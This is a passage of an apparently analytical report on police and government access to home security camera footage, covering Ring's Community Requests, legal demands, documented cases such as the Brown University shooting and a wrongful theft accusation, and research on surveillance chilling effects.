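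The closure lasted about 19 months. In April 2025 Ring announced a partnership with Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras and sells software for storing evidence. On September 4, Ring began rolling out Community Requests in the United States (Ring, 2025). The company argued that officers already went door to door for video, and that an online request was faster and left a full record. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025) objected to the partnership, noting that it came little more than a year after Ring had pledged to end police requests.

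An officer now writes the request in the Axon Evidence system. It must give the type of incident, a date and time range, a map of the area, the investigator's contact details and an investigation code. The moderation rules in Ring's *Community Request* bar requests about vague suspicious activity. If a suspect description gives only race, height, age or sex, the officer must add two distinctive features, such as clothing or a vehicle. After review, the request appears on Neighbors, and Ring owners in the area receive a notification and an email. They have 60 days to respond, and the police cannot edit or delete the request.

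Ring's *Getting started with Community Requests* suggests that owners search their recordings by typing a phrase such as "blue sedan", then choose what to send. This saves them from watching hours of video and probably makes a useful reply more likely. As before, the officer receives the owner's home and email addresses with the clip but does not learn who declined.

The biggest difference is that a clip shared through Community Requests goes straight into Axon Evidence, where the police department controls access to it and the owner cannot withdraw it. Under Request for Assistance, Ring deleted a shared clip from the agency's account after 30 days unless police had downloaded it, and police did not download the vast majority. If owners share as they did in 2021, police will now hold many clips that would previously have been deleted after 30 days.

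The change makes sense because Ring could not confirm under the old system that a downloaded copy still matched the original, and an evidence system can log who collected a file and when. Friedman and colleagues suggested such a system in 2021 as one possible fix, but warned that police might store video in it for years and that it might eventually include tools for analysing the footage.

After a shooting near Brown University in December 2025, seven residents answered a single request from Providence police with 168 clips, according to Ring (2026). That was a major case, and a request about a typical package theft would surely draw much less video.

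### Warrants, subpoenas and emergencies

Police can go to the company if a camera's owner refuses, or if they would rather not ask the owner. Ring's *Law Enforcement Information Requests* (2020) gives the fullest breakdown, for 2019. Ring received 536 search warrants that year and supplied everything police asked for in 287 cases, part of it in 136 and nothing in 113. It also supplied nothing in response to 92 of 162 subpoenas and all 30 demands from outside the United States. Ring didn't necessarily resist the demands that failed, since the owner may have had no subscription or the demand may have been too vague for Ring to find the right account.

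Demands rose quickly after that. The audit gives figures for 2020, IAPP's *Ring reports it provided record amount of doorbell footage to authorities* summarises 2021, and Gizmodo's *Amazon's Ring app will no longer make it easy for cops* gives figures for early 2023.

| Period | Demands | What Ring handed over | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 536 search warrants | Everything in 54%, part in 25%, nothing in 21% | Ring |
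| 2020 | About 1,600 search warrants | Everything in about half | Friedman and colleagues |
| 2021 | All legal demands up 65% on 2020, with warrants more than 85% of them | A record amount of data | IAPP |
| January to June 2023 | More than 2,000 government requests | Video in 40% | Gizmode |

The 2023 pace was more than 4,000 a year, over five times the 737 legal demands that Ring counted in 2019, excluding national security requests. Ring had more customers by then, and police knew it better, so the rise doesn't show that officers had become more willing to seek a warrant in a given case. In 2021, police also sent 2,774 requests to preserve account data. All these counts predate the closure of Request for Assistance, so they can't show whether police replaced voluntary requests with warrants.

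Ring's totals count legal demands rather than the people affected, so a warrant for one doorbell and a warrant for every doorbell on a street each add one. Ring declined to disclose how many users' footage police had obtained, according to All Global News' *Ring Won't Disclose User Data Shared with Police*, although Google, Apple, Microsoft and others publish the number of accounts affected. Ring says it objects to overbroad demands, such as a subpoena for the location of every Ring device in a city.

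Emergency disclosures are far rarer than legal demands. Senator Markey's office (2022) reported 11 between January and July 2022, when 2,161 police agencies were on Ring's platform. If police sent as many legal demands in that period as in the first half of 2023, emergency disclosures would equal about half a percent of that number. An Amazon spokesperson gave kidnapping and attempted murder as examples of emergencies, and said that trained staff disclose information only when a request meets the legal standard. TechYes' *Ring police neighbors app clips search warrant* reports that Google also gives police Nest footage in emergencies without a warrant.

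Ring can also keep an emergency disclosure from the owner if it thinks that telling them could be dangerous or counterproductive. Its 11 emergency disclosures don't show whether it applies its standard strictly, because Ring did not say how many emergency requests it turned down.

A company can hand over video only if it can decrypt it. In August 2026, Ring said a new encryption standard would become the default for its users worldwide (Wilmot, 2026, *Ring is changing how it protects your security camera footage*). If Ring keeps no usable key, police could no longer get footage by serving a warrant on the company and would have to seek it from the owner. The section on technical limits covers how far Ring's encryption goes.

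### Free cameras, registries and live feeds

A city can get owners to agree to share footage before there is any crime to investigate, as Akron did with its 460 free doorbells. The owner decides once, at sign-up, and that decision covers every later request, whatever the offence and whoever appears in the clip, including neighbours who had no say in the agreement.

Other agencies had tried versions of this before the audit. One lent Ring cameras to residents and kept ownership of the recordings. Another offered larger subsidies to homes with "optimal viewpoints" of the block and nearby houses, which suggests it was choosing cameras partly for their view of other people's property. Ring now bars organisations that receive donated cameras from requiring residents to share footage, register the device or prove they have installed it. That rule covers Ring's donations, so a city that buys cameras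 with its own money can still set such terms.

Residents or businesses that join a camera registry share less, telling the police only that they have a camera, where it is and how to contact them. The police get no video, but after a crime they know whom to ask for footage. Ring no longer gives agencies maps of its owners without a legal demand or an emergency, but police can use a registry to make their own map of volunteers' cameras.

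Live feeds give police the most access. Axon's Fusus software combines video from many cameras into one system that officers can watch live. According to Police1, Axon has launched a certification scheme that lets approved cameras from other manufacturers join its network, and a streetlight attachment that streams live video. Axon's partnership with Ring, covered in the same article, connects Ring to Axon Evidence, which stores the clips that owners choose to send. As announced, the link does not give officers a live view.

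An owner can still give police direct access to a camera without Ring's help. Friedman and colleagues describe one agency's pilot in which Ring users could share their video streams with police around the clock. They recommended that Ring forbid this unless elected officials had authorised it. Ring replied that a jurisdiction might decide to allow direct access, and as of the audit Ring had not prohibited customers from granting it. The voluntary system depends on owners deciding separately whether to share each clip, and a shared stream removes that decision. Where cameras are common, police would also need few participants to cover a large area. One New Jersey commander quoted in the audit said, "Our township is now entirely covered by cameras".

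### The Flock Safety link and the Super Bowl advertisement

On October 16, 2025, Ring (2025) announced that police would also be able to send Community Requests through software from Flock Safety, a company best known for cameras that read number plates. The rules would have been the same as for Axon, with owners free to ignore a request. Ring said it planned similar links with other companies.

Opponents worried about Flock's record with its own cameras. In a letter to Siminoff, Krishnamoorthi (2026), a Democratic congressman from Illinois, cited a case in which Texas authorities used Flock's network of 83,000 cameras, some in states that protect abortion access, to track down a woman who had had an abortion. He feared that clips shared voluntarily would feed a system in which police in one state can search data from another.

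The public took notice in February 2026, when Ring advertised Search Party during the Super Bowl. The feature uses AI to look for a lost dog in recordings from participating cameras nearby, then asks each owner whether to share a match. The advertisement had nothing to do with Flock or the police, but it showed a neighbourhood's cameras searching together for one target, and many viewers could imagine that target being a person. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, in a post that beSpacific republished as *No One, Including Our Furry Friends, Will Be Safer* (2026), called the advertisement a preview of a world in which household devices could identify and track anyone.

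On February 12, days after the game, the companies cancelled the integration. Ring said the work would take "significantly more time and resources than anticipated", and both companies said the integration had never launched and Flock had received no Ring customer's video. Flock Safety's *Flock and Ring Cancel Announced Community Requests Integration* (2026) gave no reason beyond letting each company serve its own customers. Neither announcement mentioned the advertisement. Given the timing, the backlash probably contributed to the decision, but Ring's explanation could also be true, since a criticized project is easier to drop if it is behind schedule.

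The cancellation left existing police access unchanged. Ring kept Community Requests, which runs through Axon, and it also kept Search Party. Krishnamoorthi complained that Search Party was on by default for cameras that save video to the cloud and took six steps to turn off. His letter also cited a leaked email, reported by 404 Media, in which Siminoff told staff that the technology was "first for finding dogs" and would later help to "zero out crime in neighborhoods". Krishnamoorthi asked Ring for its communications about using such features to identify people, its procedures for answering federal agencies, and any contracts with those agencies. He gave Ring until March 12, 2026 to reply.

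### Whether immigration authorities can reach footage

Ring says federal agencies cannot use its request tool. It promised this during the audit because, it said, immigration and federal agencies do not answer to local communities. Its current rules limit Community Requests to local public safety agencies, such as city and county police, which may make requests only for their own investigations.

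Federal agents can still seek data from Ring in other ways. Ring answers valid warrants from federal and local courts. By law, it may report national security requests only in broad ranges, and the range for 2019 was "0–249". In 2025 Markey asked whether Ring shares face recognition data, voluntarily or under a legal demand, with the Department of Homeland Security, which includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Ring neither confirmed nor denied it and referred him to its law enforcement guidelines.

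Critics are more concerned about local police who cooperate with ICE. Once a clip is in Axon Evidence, the department that asked for it decides who else may see it, and Ring's published rules for Community Requests do not bar it from passing the clip on. Some police and sheriffs' departments have also signed 287(g) agreements, named after a section of immigration law, which let their officers enforce immigration law. An immigration case could then count as the department's own investigation.

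Ring's rules would make it difficult for police to openly ask residents for help finding an undocumented neighbour. Each request is public and names an incident type, so the whole area would see the post, and moderators would probably reject it. But moderators cannot tell from a request about a car break-in whether the department will later give the clips to a federal agency for another purpose.

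Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon found that Homeland Security agencies had briefly had direct access to Flock's systems in a pilot programme and had also obtained data by coordinating with local police, according to a blog post by Awesome Capital (2026), which is a weak source for his findings. The findings make onward sharing of Ring footage plausible, but they are not evidence that it has happened. The comparison with home cameras is imperfect because Flock's number-plate readers log every passing car, and police can search the log without asking anyone. Police get a home camera clip only when an owner or a judge agrees, or in an emergency, so they would have much less footage to pass on.

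If ICE obtained even a few clips this way, the people in them could be seriously affected, because a doorbell clip can show who lives at an address and when they leave for work. An owner who shared a clip to help police investigate a burglary could not take it back.

### Neighbours in the United Kingdom

Amazon chose October 21, 2026 to launch the app in Britain, where it is spelled Neighbours. Eastern Eye's *Amazon's Ring Takes Aim at Neighbourhood WhatsApp Groups* (2026) describes it as a competitor to the chat groups many streets already have. *Ring launches new feature that helps neighbours share local alerts* (Wilmot, 2026) reports that the free service also includes Search Party for Dogs.

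Ring has described Community Requests as a service for agencies in the United States, so the British launch does not by itself give British police that tool. Officers in Britain can ask an owner for a clip, or submit a demand to Ring through a separate Amazon portal for UK and EU police. Fraser Sampson, a former UK biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, still responded to the launch by raising the prospect of community watch groups becoming extensions of police surveillance, in an article called *When neighbourhood watch becomes a biometric surveillance network* (2026).

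The American history gives some weight to the concern that Amazon could add police requests to the British app. Only 62 US agencies joined the police side of Ring's app in 2018, but more than 1,600 followed in the next two years. British forces have also worked with Ring. In 2019 several of them had partnerships with Amazon to hand out thousands of its doorbells, according to Big Brother Watch's *Police partnerships with Amazon over front-door surveillance devices* (2019). If Amazon did add the requests, it could send them to residents who already use the app.

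### Clips that Ring cannot count

Ring's figures cover only what passes through Ring. When an owner downloads a clip and emails it to a detective, or lets an officer film the phone's screen, Ring has no record that police received it. Ring had no request tool from late January 2024 to September 2025, so owners who volunteered clips to police in that period did so by other means. Sharing clips directly may well be the most common route even now, since it needs no Axon account and works with any make of camera.

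Police also do not need to make a request to see what residents post on Neighbors, so Ring's request totals do not include officers' use of home camera footage posted there.

Company figures also don't show what happens after police receive the footage. Ring told the auditors that it had no information on how often its data helped an investigation. Friedman and colleagues could not find out how often police ran faces or number plates from Ring clips through their own recognition software. They recommended that lawmakers require police to log each search, including the officer's name, the type of incident, the footage viewed or downloaded and whether the search produced anything useful, and to publish the totals.

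## Documented uses of home camera footage

Police seldom log what they do with home camera footage, so the best evidence of how people use it comes from individual cases.

### The Brown University shooting

On December 13, 2025, a gunman killed two students and wounded nine others at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island, then walked away through the surrounding streets. Police later identified him as Claudio Neves Valente, a 48-year-old former graduate student. Two days after the shooting, he killed a professor in Massachusetts.

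The Providence Police Department's *Providence Incident Report* (2026) describes footage of the suspect on foot from an exterior camera before the attack, from a university shuttle bus just after it, and from streets along his route. The report's clearest use of a Ring camera is a height estimate. FBI investigators took two stills from a Ring video on Manning Street in which the suspect stood upright, compared him with fixed objects such as a fence gate, and estimated his height at between 5 feet 7 and 5 feet 9 inches (170 to 175 cm). His driver's licence listed 5 feet 9. The estimate was sound, but it fits a large share of American men, so it could rule out suspects but not identify one.

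Police could not identify Neves Valente from video alone. He wore a medical mask that defeated face recognition, used a phone that was hard to trace and switched number plates, according to O'Brien (2025), in *How the 'Reddit Detective Agency' and surveillance technology helped find the suspect*. The key lead came from a man known publicly only as John, who had noticed the suspect lock and unlock a car near the campus. On December 15 John posted on Reddit that police should look into a grey Nissan with Florida plates, possibly a rental. An anonymous tipster sent police the post the next day. Detectives watched their footage again and found a grey-blue Nissan that they had not connected with the suspect before.

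Police then searched the number-plate cameras run by Flock Safety and found the car at least 14 times. The plate led to a rental company in Boston, and its records gave them Neves Valente's name. On December 18 officers found him dead in a storage facility in New Hampshire.

Ring claims a larger part in this, saying that one of the clips residents sent in reply to the Community Request identified a key witness, which helped lead police to the suspect's vehicle. If the witness was John, the claim is partly right. Ocean State Media's *How a Reddit post unlocked the investigation into the Brown University shooting* reports that police canvassing the neighbourhood found security footage of a man interacting with the suspect. They released stills of the man on December 17, and John approached officers within hours. He recognised the car in his interview, but he had described it on Reddit two days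 earlier without any camera's help, and police already had the post when they published his picture.

Doorbell cameras filmed the suspect walking, while Flock's plate readers covered his movements by car. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told O'Brien that users cannot search the company's cameras for people. The connection between the man and the car came from a passer-by.

The city later hired the Police Executive Research Forum, a research and consulting firm, to review the response. According to the city's summary, the review credited several independent sources of evidence, including video, witnesses, plate readers, rental records and phone data. Ocean State Media's *Providence gets high marks for Brown shooting response, but report flags gaps* (2026) reports that many of the review's facts came from the agencies under review, so it is not a fully independent check on what each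 source contributed.

### The Guthrie kidnapping and the deleted video

Nancy Guthrie, the 84-year-old mother of the American television presenter Savannah Guthrie, disappeared from her home in Tucson, Arizona, early on February 1, 2026. She had a Google Nest doorbell but no paid subscription. According to the sheriff's timeline in ABC News' *Nancy Guthrie abduction* (2026), the doorbell disconnected at 1:47 a.m. and its software detected a person at 2:12. At 2:28 her pacemaker app lost contact with her phone. Relatives discovered she was missing shortly before noon.

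Sheriff Chris Nanos said at first that there was no video, because without a subscription the system records over old footage. According to Tom's Guide, this doorbell keeps about three hours of clips for owners who don't pay. Anything it saved at 2:12 a.m. would have disappeared from her account soon after 5 a.m., nearly seven hours before anyone knew she was gone.

On February 10 the FBI nevertheless released Nest footage of a masked person outside her door. FBI director Kash Patel said investigators had recovered it from "residual data located in backend systems". CNN media analyst Brian Stelter, quoted in Fortune (2026), said Google had recovered the footage in a technically complex process that took several days.

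Google has not published an account of how the footage was recovered. Jim Jones, who directs the digital forensics programme at George Mason University, offers a likely explanation in Michigan Public's *How the FBI might have gotten inaccessible camera footage* (2026). The camera probably sent the clip to Google's servers whether or not the owner subscribed. Once Google's systems registered that there was no subscription, Google had no duty to keep the clip and may have moved it to a separate storage area to await deletion. Deleting a file often just marks its space as free, so the data can be recovered until something overwrites it. If Jones is right, recovery depends on how quickly investigators ask and how busy the storage is, so police can't count on it in the next case.

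This matters to people who assumed that their video would not be stored if they didn't pay for a subscription. A subscription determines which video the owner can open, but the company may keep video for some time after the owner loses access. Patel publicly described work with "private sector partners" but did not say whether Google acted on a warrant or volunteered the data.

The footage has not solved the case, and by November 2 police had named no main suspect or person of interest, according to CNN's *Authorities rule out new ransom note as not credible* (2026). Jamie Siminoff, Ring's founder, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) that police might have solved it "if there was more cameras on the house". But Nanos said the house already had several cameras, and the one at the front door filmed the intruder from close by without showing who it was, though another angle might have caught a vehicle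 or an unmasked face.

### Los Angeles police and the 2020 protests

Protests spread across the United States after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd on May 25, 2020. On June 2, the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) set up the Safe L.A. Task Force, which the FBI joined, to investigate crimes committed during the protests. Through a public records request, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) obtained emails in which the LAPD asked Ring owners for footage.

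One email explicitly concerns the protests. Detective Gerry Chamberlain wrote on behalf of the task force that during recent protests "individuals were injured & property was looted, damaged, and destroyed". To identify those responsible, he asked owners to submit copies of any video they had for an incident; the LAPD redacted its details before releasing the email. The Intercept (2021), which prints the fullest version, dates the email July 16, 2020, while EFF's caption gives June 16. Chamberlain told owners that sharing was "entirely optional", and a large button below linked to the Ring app.

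The department also redacted the dates and times of the footage it wanted, so the scope of the request is impossible to judge. Requests at the time could cover up to 12 hours of video, long enough to capture an entire march as well as a single broken window. It is unclear whether the email went to one household or hundreds.

Other requests may have been connected. On the morning of June 1, after one of the city's largest protests, Chamberlain asked Ring owners for footage and received some from at least one of them within two hours. The LAPD redacted the subject of that request too. His unit joined the task force the next day, which suggests a connection, but he could have been investigating something else.

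When EFF asked for an explanation, the LAPD would not name a specific crime. It said the task force had used "several methods in an attempt to identify those involved in criminal behavior", including surveillance footage, and that investigators commonly ask businesses and residents for it. Ring told The Intercept that it prohibited requests about lawful activities such as protests, and that it believed Chamberlain was looking for people responsible for theft, damage and injury. Ring's rules also required a valid case number, according to the BBC's *Los Angeles police 'wanted Amazon Ring BLM protest footage'*.

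EFF describes the requests as "specifically targeting" footage of Black-led protests against police violence. The one readable email supports a narrower claim, that police used Ring to ask for protest-related video to find people who had committed crimes. On its face, that is an ordinary investigation.

But a camera pointed at a march records everyone in it. According to city police data cited by The Intercept, 6 to 7 percent of protests involved any violence, including violence by officers, so most people in such footage would have done nothing wrong. The Intercept also notes that Ring's system offered no way to remove them from a clip before sharing it. The task force had told the Los Angeles Times that it was using face recognition to identify suspects, though nobody has shown that it ran Ring clips through the software. The next section covers surveys and experiments on how many people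 stay away from protests because of cameras.

EFF had to file a records request to learn how much footage the LAPD wanted because the department's requests, unlike today's Community Requests, were not public.

### The accusation against Chrisanna Elser

On September 22, 2025, somebody took a package worth $25 or less from a porch in Bow Mar, a small town near Denver, Colorado. Five days later, Sergeant Jamie Milliman of the Columbine Valley police, who also cover Bow Mar, knocked on Chrisanna Elser's door and accused her of the theft, telling her he had "no doubt." According to The Colorado Sun (2025), his evidence was a doorbell video of the thief, which the victim had given police, and Flock camera footage of Elser's green Rivian truck driving through the town between 11:52 a.m. and 12:09 p.m. on the day of the theft.

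Each source was probably accurate about what it captured. Elser had driven through Bow Mar on her way to a noon appointment with her tailor, and the video did show a person stealing a package. The mistake was identifying her as the thief. Milliman cited no evidence connecting the truck to the porch, and when Elser later found the video on Nextdoor, she saw the thief run away without getting into a truck.

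Milliman would not show her the video, and when she offered footage from her truck's cameras, he said she could bring it to court. He gave her a summons for a December hearing. Elser, a financial advisor who feared that a theft charge would hurt her career, spent the following days gathering evidence. She collected her phone's location history, surveillance images from the tailor's building, and the truck's GPS data and dashboard video, which showed two trips through town without a stop. She sent the evidence to the police chief on October 11. Four days later he voided the summons and told her the evidence was "nicely done btw".

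Her case shows how ordinary video can lead to a false accusation without any software error. An officer with a list of cars near a crime and a clip of a stranger can find someone on the list who seems to fit. A longer list includes more innocent people, which makes a coincidental match more likely. The section on face recognition tests covers false face matches, which are a separate risk.

Elser cleared herself with tracking data from her own devices. Someone with an older car and no location history might have had only a denial to offer. The chief reprimanded Milliman in November and ordered extra training in de-escalation, community relations and interviewing. In his letter, which The Colorado Sun (2025) obtained through a records request, he criticized the sergeant's manner but cited no error in how Milliman had used the footage.

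### Footage of officers

The public knows what Milliman said at Elser's door partly because her Ring doorbell recorded it. He told her that nobody could get "a breath of fresh air" in or out of Bow Mar without police knowing, and that she had driven there about 20 times in the past month. 404 Media's *Cop Used Flock to Wrongfully Accuse a Woman* later included police body camera footage in which he yelled at her over the phone when she told him about her evidence. Elser could release her clip at once, whereas a police department controls the footage from its officers' cameras.

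Footage from private cameras matters more when officers aren't wearing any. In July 2026, an ICE agent in Houston shot and killed Lorenzo Salgado Araujo, an undocumented Mexican immigrant. The agents were not wearing body cameras. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that The Washington Post used video from nearby homes and businesses to piece together a nearly continuous six-minute view of the pursuit. The video showed agents aggressively following his van and then approaching it on foot. None of the cameras clearly caught the shot, so the footage does not settle whether the shooting was justified.

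The clearest recent example of video overturning an official account came from a public camera. After an ICE agent shot Julio Cesar Sosa-Celis in Minneapolis in January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security said that he and his cousin had violently attacked the agent. Both men faced federal charges, which the Justice Department dropped in February. *ICE's story of a Minneapolis shooting fell apart* (Mascarenhas and Alvarado) describes city camera video of the minutes before the shot that helps explain why the agency's account collapsed. A city can withhold footage from its own cameras for as long as the law allows, whereas reporters in Houston could ask dozens of camera owners for video. Because cities don't control privately owned cameras, officials can find it harder to suppress the footage, but city councils also have no vote on the cameras.

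### Hacked cameras

Criminals have mostly broken into home cameras through weak or reused passwords. In its 2023 complaint against Ring, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that hackers had compromised the accounts of about 55,000 American customers between January 2019 and March 2020, many by trying passwords stolen from other websites. Some intruders watched live video, and others spoke through the cameras to threaten or insult people in the room, including children. Ring began requiring a second login step in February 2020.

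South Korean police announced in November 2025 that they had arrested four people in a larger case, the hacking of about 120,000 internet-connected cameras in homes and businesses. They said two of the four had made sexual videos from the footage and sold them to a foreign website. Many of the cameras had simple passwords.

Armies have used the same weakness. In January 2024 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said Russian intelligence had taken over two cameras at residential buildings in Kyiv and used them to watch air defences during a missile attack. According to the SBU, the hackers turned one camera, on a balcony, towards the area they wanted to see and streamed the footage on YouTube. The SBU is a party to the war, but its account fits what others have found. In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Britain and allied countries said Russian military intelligence had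 targeted more than 10,000 cameras, about four fifths of them in Ukraine, to track aid shipments. Those cameras were near border crossings, railway stations and military sites, and probably few were doorbell cameras.

Apart from the attacks on Ring, most of these attacks hit cameras that accept connections directly from the internet. With a Ring or Nest camera, an outsider normally has to break into the owner's account or the company's systems. This arrangement protects a single household better, but a breach at the company could expose far more people at once.

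### Sharp Eyes in China

China has gone furthest in trying to join cameras with different owners into one police system. Its programme, Sharp Eyes, is named after a Communist Party slogan that the people's eyes are sharp. It grew out of a scheme in rural Shandong province in about 2013, where residents could watch local security cameras on their televisions and press a button to alert the authorities. In 2015 nine central government agencies set a 2020 target of complete video coverage of key public areas, with networked cameras and video shared between agencies.

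Planners meant the network to include private cameras. Officials classify cameras as run by police, run by other public bodies, or privately owned, such as those in shops and housing compounds, and local governments have worked to connect all three kinds. Police on a connected network can watch without asking an owner for each clip, which goes well beyond anything documented for Ring.

It is much less certain how much of Sharp Eyes' private camera network works. Most public information comes from government plans, purchasing notices and state media, which show what officials wanted and bought. A contract to connect cameras in a town's shops doesn't show that the feeds work or that anyone watches them, and older cameras from different makers can be hard to link. The private cameras in these sources also belong mainly to businesses and housing compounds. There is little evidence that Sharp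 Eyes routinely takes in cameras that households bought for their own front doors, so the program is better evidence of what a state can require than of what has happened to home cameras. In Shandong, video also went from public cameras into people's living rooms, the opposite direction from Ring's.

### How these cases came to light

Google has recovered video that its customer could no longer open, and Los Angeles police have sought protest-related footage through Ring. These cases show that such uses are possible, not how often they occur. Police have sent many thousands of requests through Ring, but the public can examine what happened after only a handful.

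The known cases are also a skewed sample, because somebody had a reason to publicise each one. Ring mentioned the Brown investigation in the blog post announcing the end of its link with Flock, and Flock promoted its own role in the case. No company has a comparable reason to publicise requests that produced useless video. Police have little incentive to publicise mistaken accusations, and the one against Elser became news because she could disprove it and had a recording of the officer. A person who accepted a fine for a $25 theft to avoid a trial would leave almost no trace. The protest emails came out through a records request, with most of the details missing.

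Footage therefore probably solves serious crimes less often than publicity suggests, and misleads police or records people doing nothing wrong more often. The size of these biases is unknown, and estimating them would require following a random sample of requests for footage to the outcome of each investigation.

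## Surveys, interviews and experiments on whether people change their behaviour

Home cameras could change the behaviour of many people whom police never investigate. Someone might skip a march, stop visiting a friend or cross the road because a camera faces the pavement, and no case file would show it. Researchers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful speech, assembly or movement because they expect someone to be watching.

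### What would count as evidence

People who dislike cameras but don't change their behaviour are uncomfortable, and American courts have refused to treat discomfort as an injury. In Laird v. Tatum (1972), the US Supreme Court turned away a challenge to the Army's collection of information on civilians, ruling that a "subjective" chill was no substitute for actual or threatened harm. In 2013 it called similar fears about the National Security Agency (NSA) too speculative. The legal scholar Daniel Solove, whom Penney (2016) quotes in *Chilling Effects*, sees problems both with demanding proof of a chill and with taking people's word for it. Nobody can know for certain what people would have done without the surveillance, but if their own word, often the main evidence, were enough, anyone could claim a chill.

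The best evidence would be a record showing that people did something lawful less often once they knew about the cameras, compared with a similar group or period without them. People's memories of changing their habits are weaker evidence, and their predictions about an imagined situation are weaker still. Stated concern is the weakest, because many people worry about privacy and do nothing about it. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026), a study of smart homes, notes that convenience and security often outweigh users' stated worries.

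### Couriers, neighbours and immigrants

The most direct evidence on home cameras comes from delivery drivers, who pass more of them in a day than almost anyone else. For *At the Digital Doorstep* (2022), published by the research group Data & Society, Nguyen and Zelickson interviewed doorbell owners and drivers across the United States, focusing on Amazon Flex drivers, independent contractors who deliver parcels in their own cars. In Marketplace's *What the era of “doorbell surveillance” means for delivery drivers* (2022), Nguyen said drivers always noticed the camera and knew somebody might be watching. Some waved or said hello without knowing if anyone was home. They put packages down more gently and gestured to show the camera where they had left them, and one driver apologised to it after knocking something over.

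The owners' accounts suggest that drivers had reason to be careful. One woman checked her app at least three to five times a day when she expected a delivery, then watched the driver at work. Other owners told drivers where to put things, complained to the retailer, posted clips on Neighbors or Nextdoor, or reported drivers to the police. Some owners believed the camera "encourages virtuous behavior", according to VICE's *Ring Cameras Are Being Used to Control and Surveil Overworked Delivery Workers*. Several Black drivers felt neighbours watched them more because of their race.

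Nguyen and Zelickson conclude that the main use of these cameras in practice is to monitor, instruct and punish workers. Their interviews can't support a claim that broad, because owners who are asked about deliveries will mostly talk about deliveries. The interviews do show that some people say they behave differently in front of a home camera.

Whether this is a chilling effect depends on the definition. The drivers still went to the door, because their job required it, and setting a parcel down gently does little harm to anyone. But Penney has since argued that chilling effects include pressure to conform, which would cover a worker who acts politely for an unseen customer. The customer's power over the driver's work probably matters more than the camera, and that power doesn't extend to a neighbour walking past the same doorbell, who has no rating to protect.

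Much less is known about neighbours and passers-by. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) reviews research on visitors, people who live with the device (such as tenants and relatives), and people with no connection to the household. These people's concerns depend heavily on their relationship with the owner. In *Broadening Privacy and Surveillance* (2024), researchers showed participants fictional scenarios about smart home cameras, and many talked about power. One renter did not want landlords to "record everything all the time".

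The closest recent survey of bystanders is about camera glasses. *Mind the Gap* (2026) surveyed 293 potential bystanders and 232 current or potential wearers about their concerns and intentions in different places and with different company. Glasses move with the wearer, whereas neighbours can learn where a fixed doorbell camera is. Neither this survey nor the scenario study recorded what participants later did.

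A survey of passers-by could also find little change in behaviour simply because few of them had noticed the cameras. Bystanders often don't know that a device is there or what it does, and *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025), an analysis of the privacy policies of 20 doorbells and cameras, finds that manufacturers leave owners to deal with the people their devices record.

Recent reporting on immigrants describes camera owners reconsidering their devices. Ashour (2026), in *Surveillance At Your Front Door*, interviewed Sharareh Drury, an Iranian American journalist in California, who watched Ring's Super Bowl advertisement for Search Party with her family. She told her father, "This isn't about dogs, this is about catching people," and wondered whether to take down her own Ring camera. After the same advertisement, some owners publicly switched off their devices or cancelled their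 subscriptions, according to The Avery Review. These owners did change their behaviour, but by withdrawing from a surveillance system, which is close to the opposite of giving up a lawful activity because of one.

Landes's *Ring Cameras May Put Children in Danger From ICE This Halloween* reports that in late October 2026 the campaign group Fight for the Future urged Ring owners to disable or cover their cameras on Halloween night to record fewer trick-or-treating children. The group was concerned about data sharing. Nobody appears to have measured how many owners followed the advice or whether any immigrant families stayed in.

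An account from Brooklyn comes closer to showing a chilling effect, though the camera belonged to the police. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes an earlier report in which an imam said some worshippers had told him they would pray at home because of the camera outside the mosque. The camera was fixed and visible, like a doorbell camera, and it reportedly discouraged a lawful activity. But the account is second-hand, has no numbers, and concerns a community that the New York police had watched for years.

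### Wikipedia readers after the Snowden leaks

Penney's own study measured behaviour, which the doorbell research did not. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, which revealed PRISM, an online surveillance programme. Penney wanted to know if people then avoided reading about terrorism. He tracked monthly views, from January 2012 to August 2014, of 48 Wikipedia articles matching terrorism keywords on a Department of Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack".

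Average monthly views fell from 2.78 million before the leaks to 2.25 million after them, or about 19 percent. An average can fall for many reasons, so Penney also fitted a model called an interrupted time series:

views = β₀ + β₁ × month + β₂ × (1 after the leaks, 0 before) + β₃ × (months since the leaks)

Here β₁ is the trend before June 2013, β₂ is the immediate change that month, and β₃ is any change in the trend afterwards. The model estimated an immediate drop of more than 30 percent. When Penney removed the article on Hamas, whose readership had risen sharply during two wars in Gaza, the estimated drop shrank to 24 percent. The trend also reversed, from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000.

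Total traffic to English Wikipedia also fell 15 percent that June, so traffic to the terrorism articles fell about 11 percent relative to the site as a whole (0.76 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.89). Penney also compared the 30 articles that raised the most privacy concern with articles on security agencies, which should worry readers less. After correcting for the correlation between one month's traffic and the next, Penney found that traffic had fallen 25 percent for the first group and a statistically insignificant 7 percent for the second. Traffic to articles on infrastructure barely changed.

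The evidence for the sudden drop is stronger than the evidence for the long decline. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that the study counted only desktop views at a time when readers were moving to phones. That shift could cause a slow decline in any article's views, although the comparison articles, which faced the same shift, showed no significant change in trend. The shift is unlikely to explain a drop within a single month.

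Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Penney reads this as a sign of avoidance, but it is below the midpoint of 3. If fear of surveillance caused the drop in traffic, the drop probably came from a minority of readers.

### Experiments that remind people of surveillance

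Experiments can show cause more cleanly because researchers randomly choose who receives a reminder of surveillance. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports an experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023, less than two years after the government put down mass protests, killing hundreds and arresting thousands. Before answering political questions, some participants read that the government could access information about their online activity, others read that encryption kept their answers confidential, and a control group read neither.

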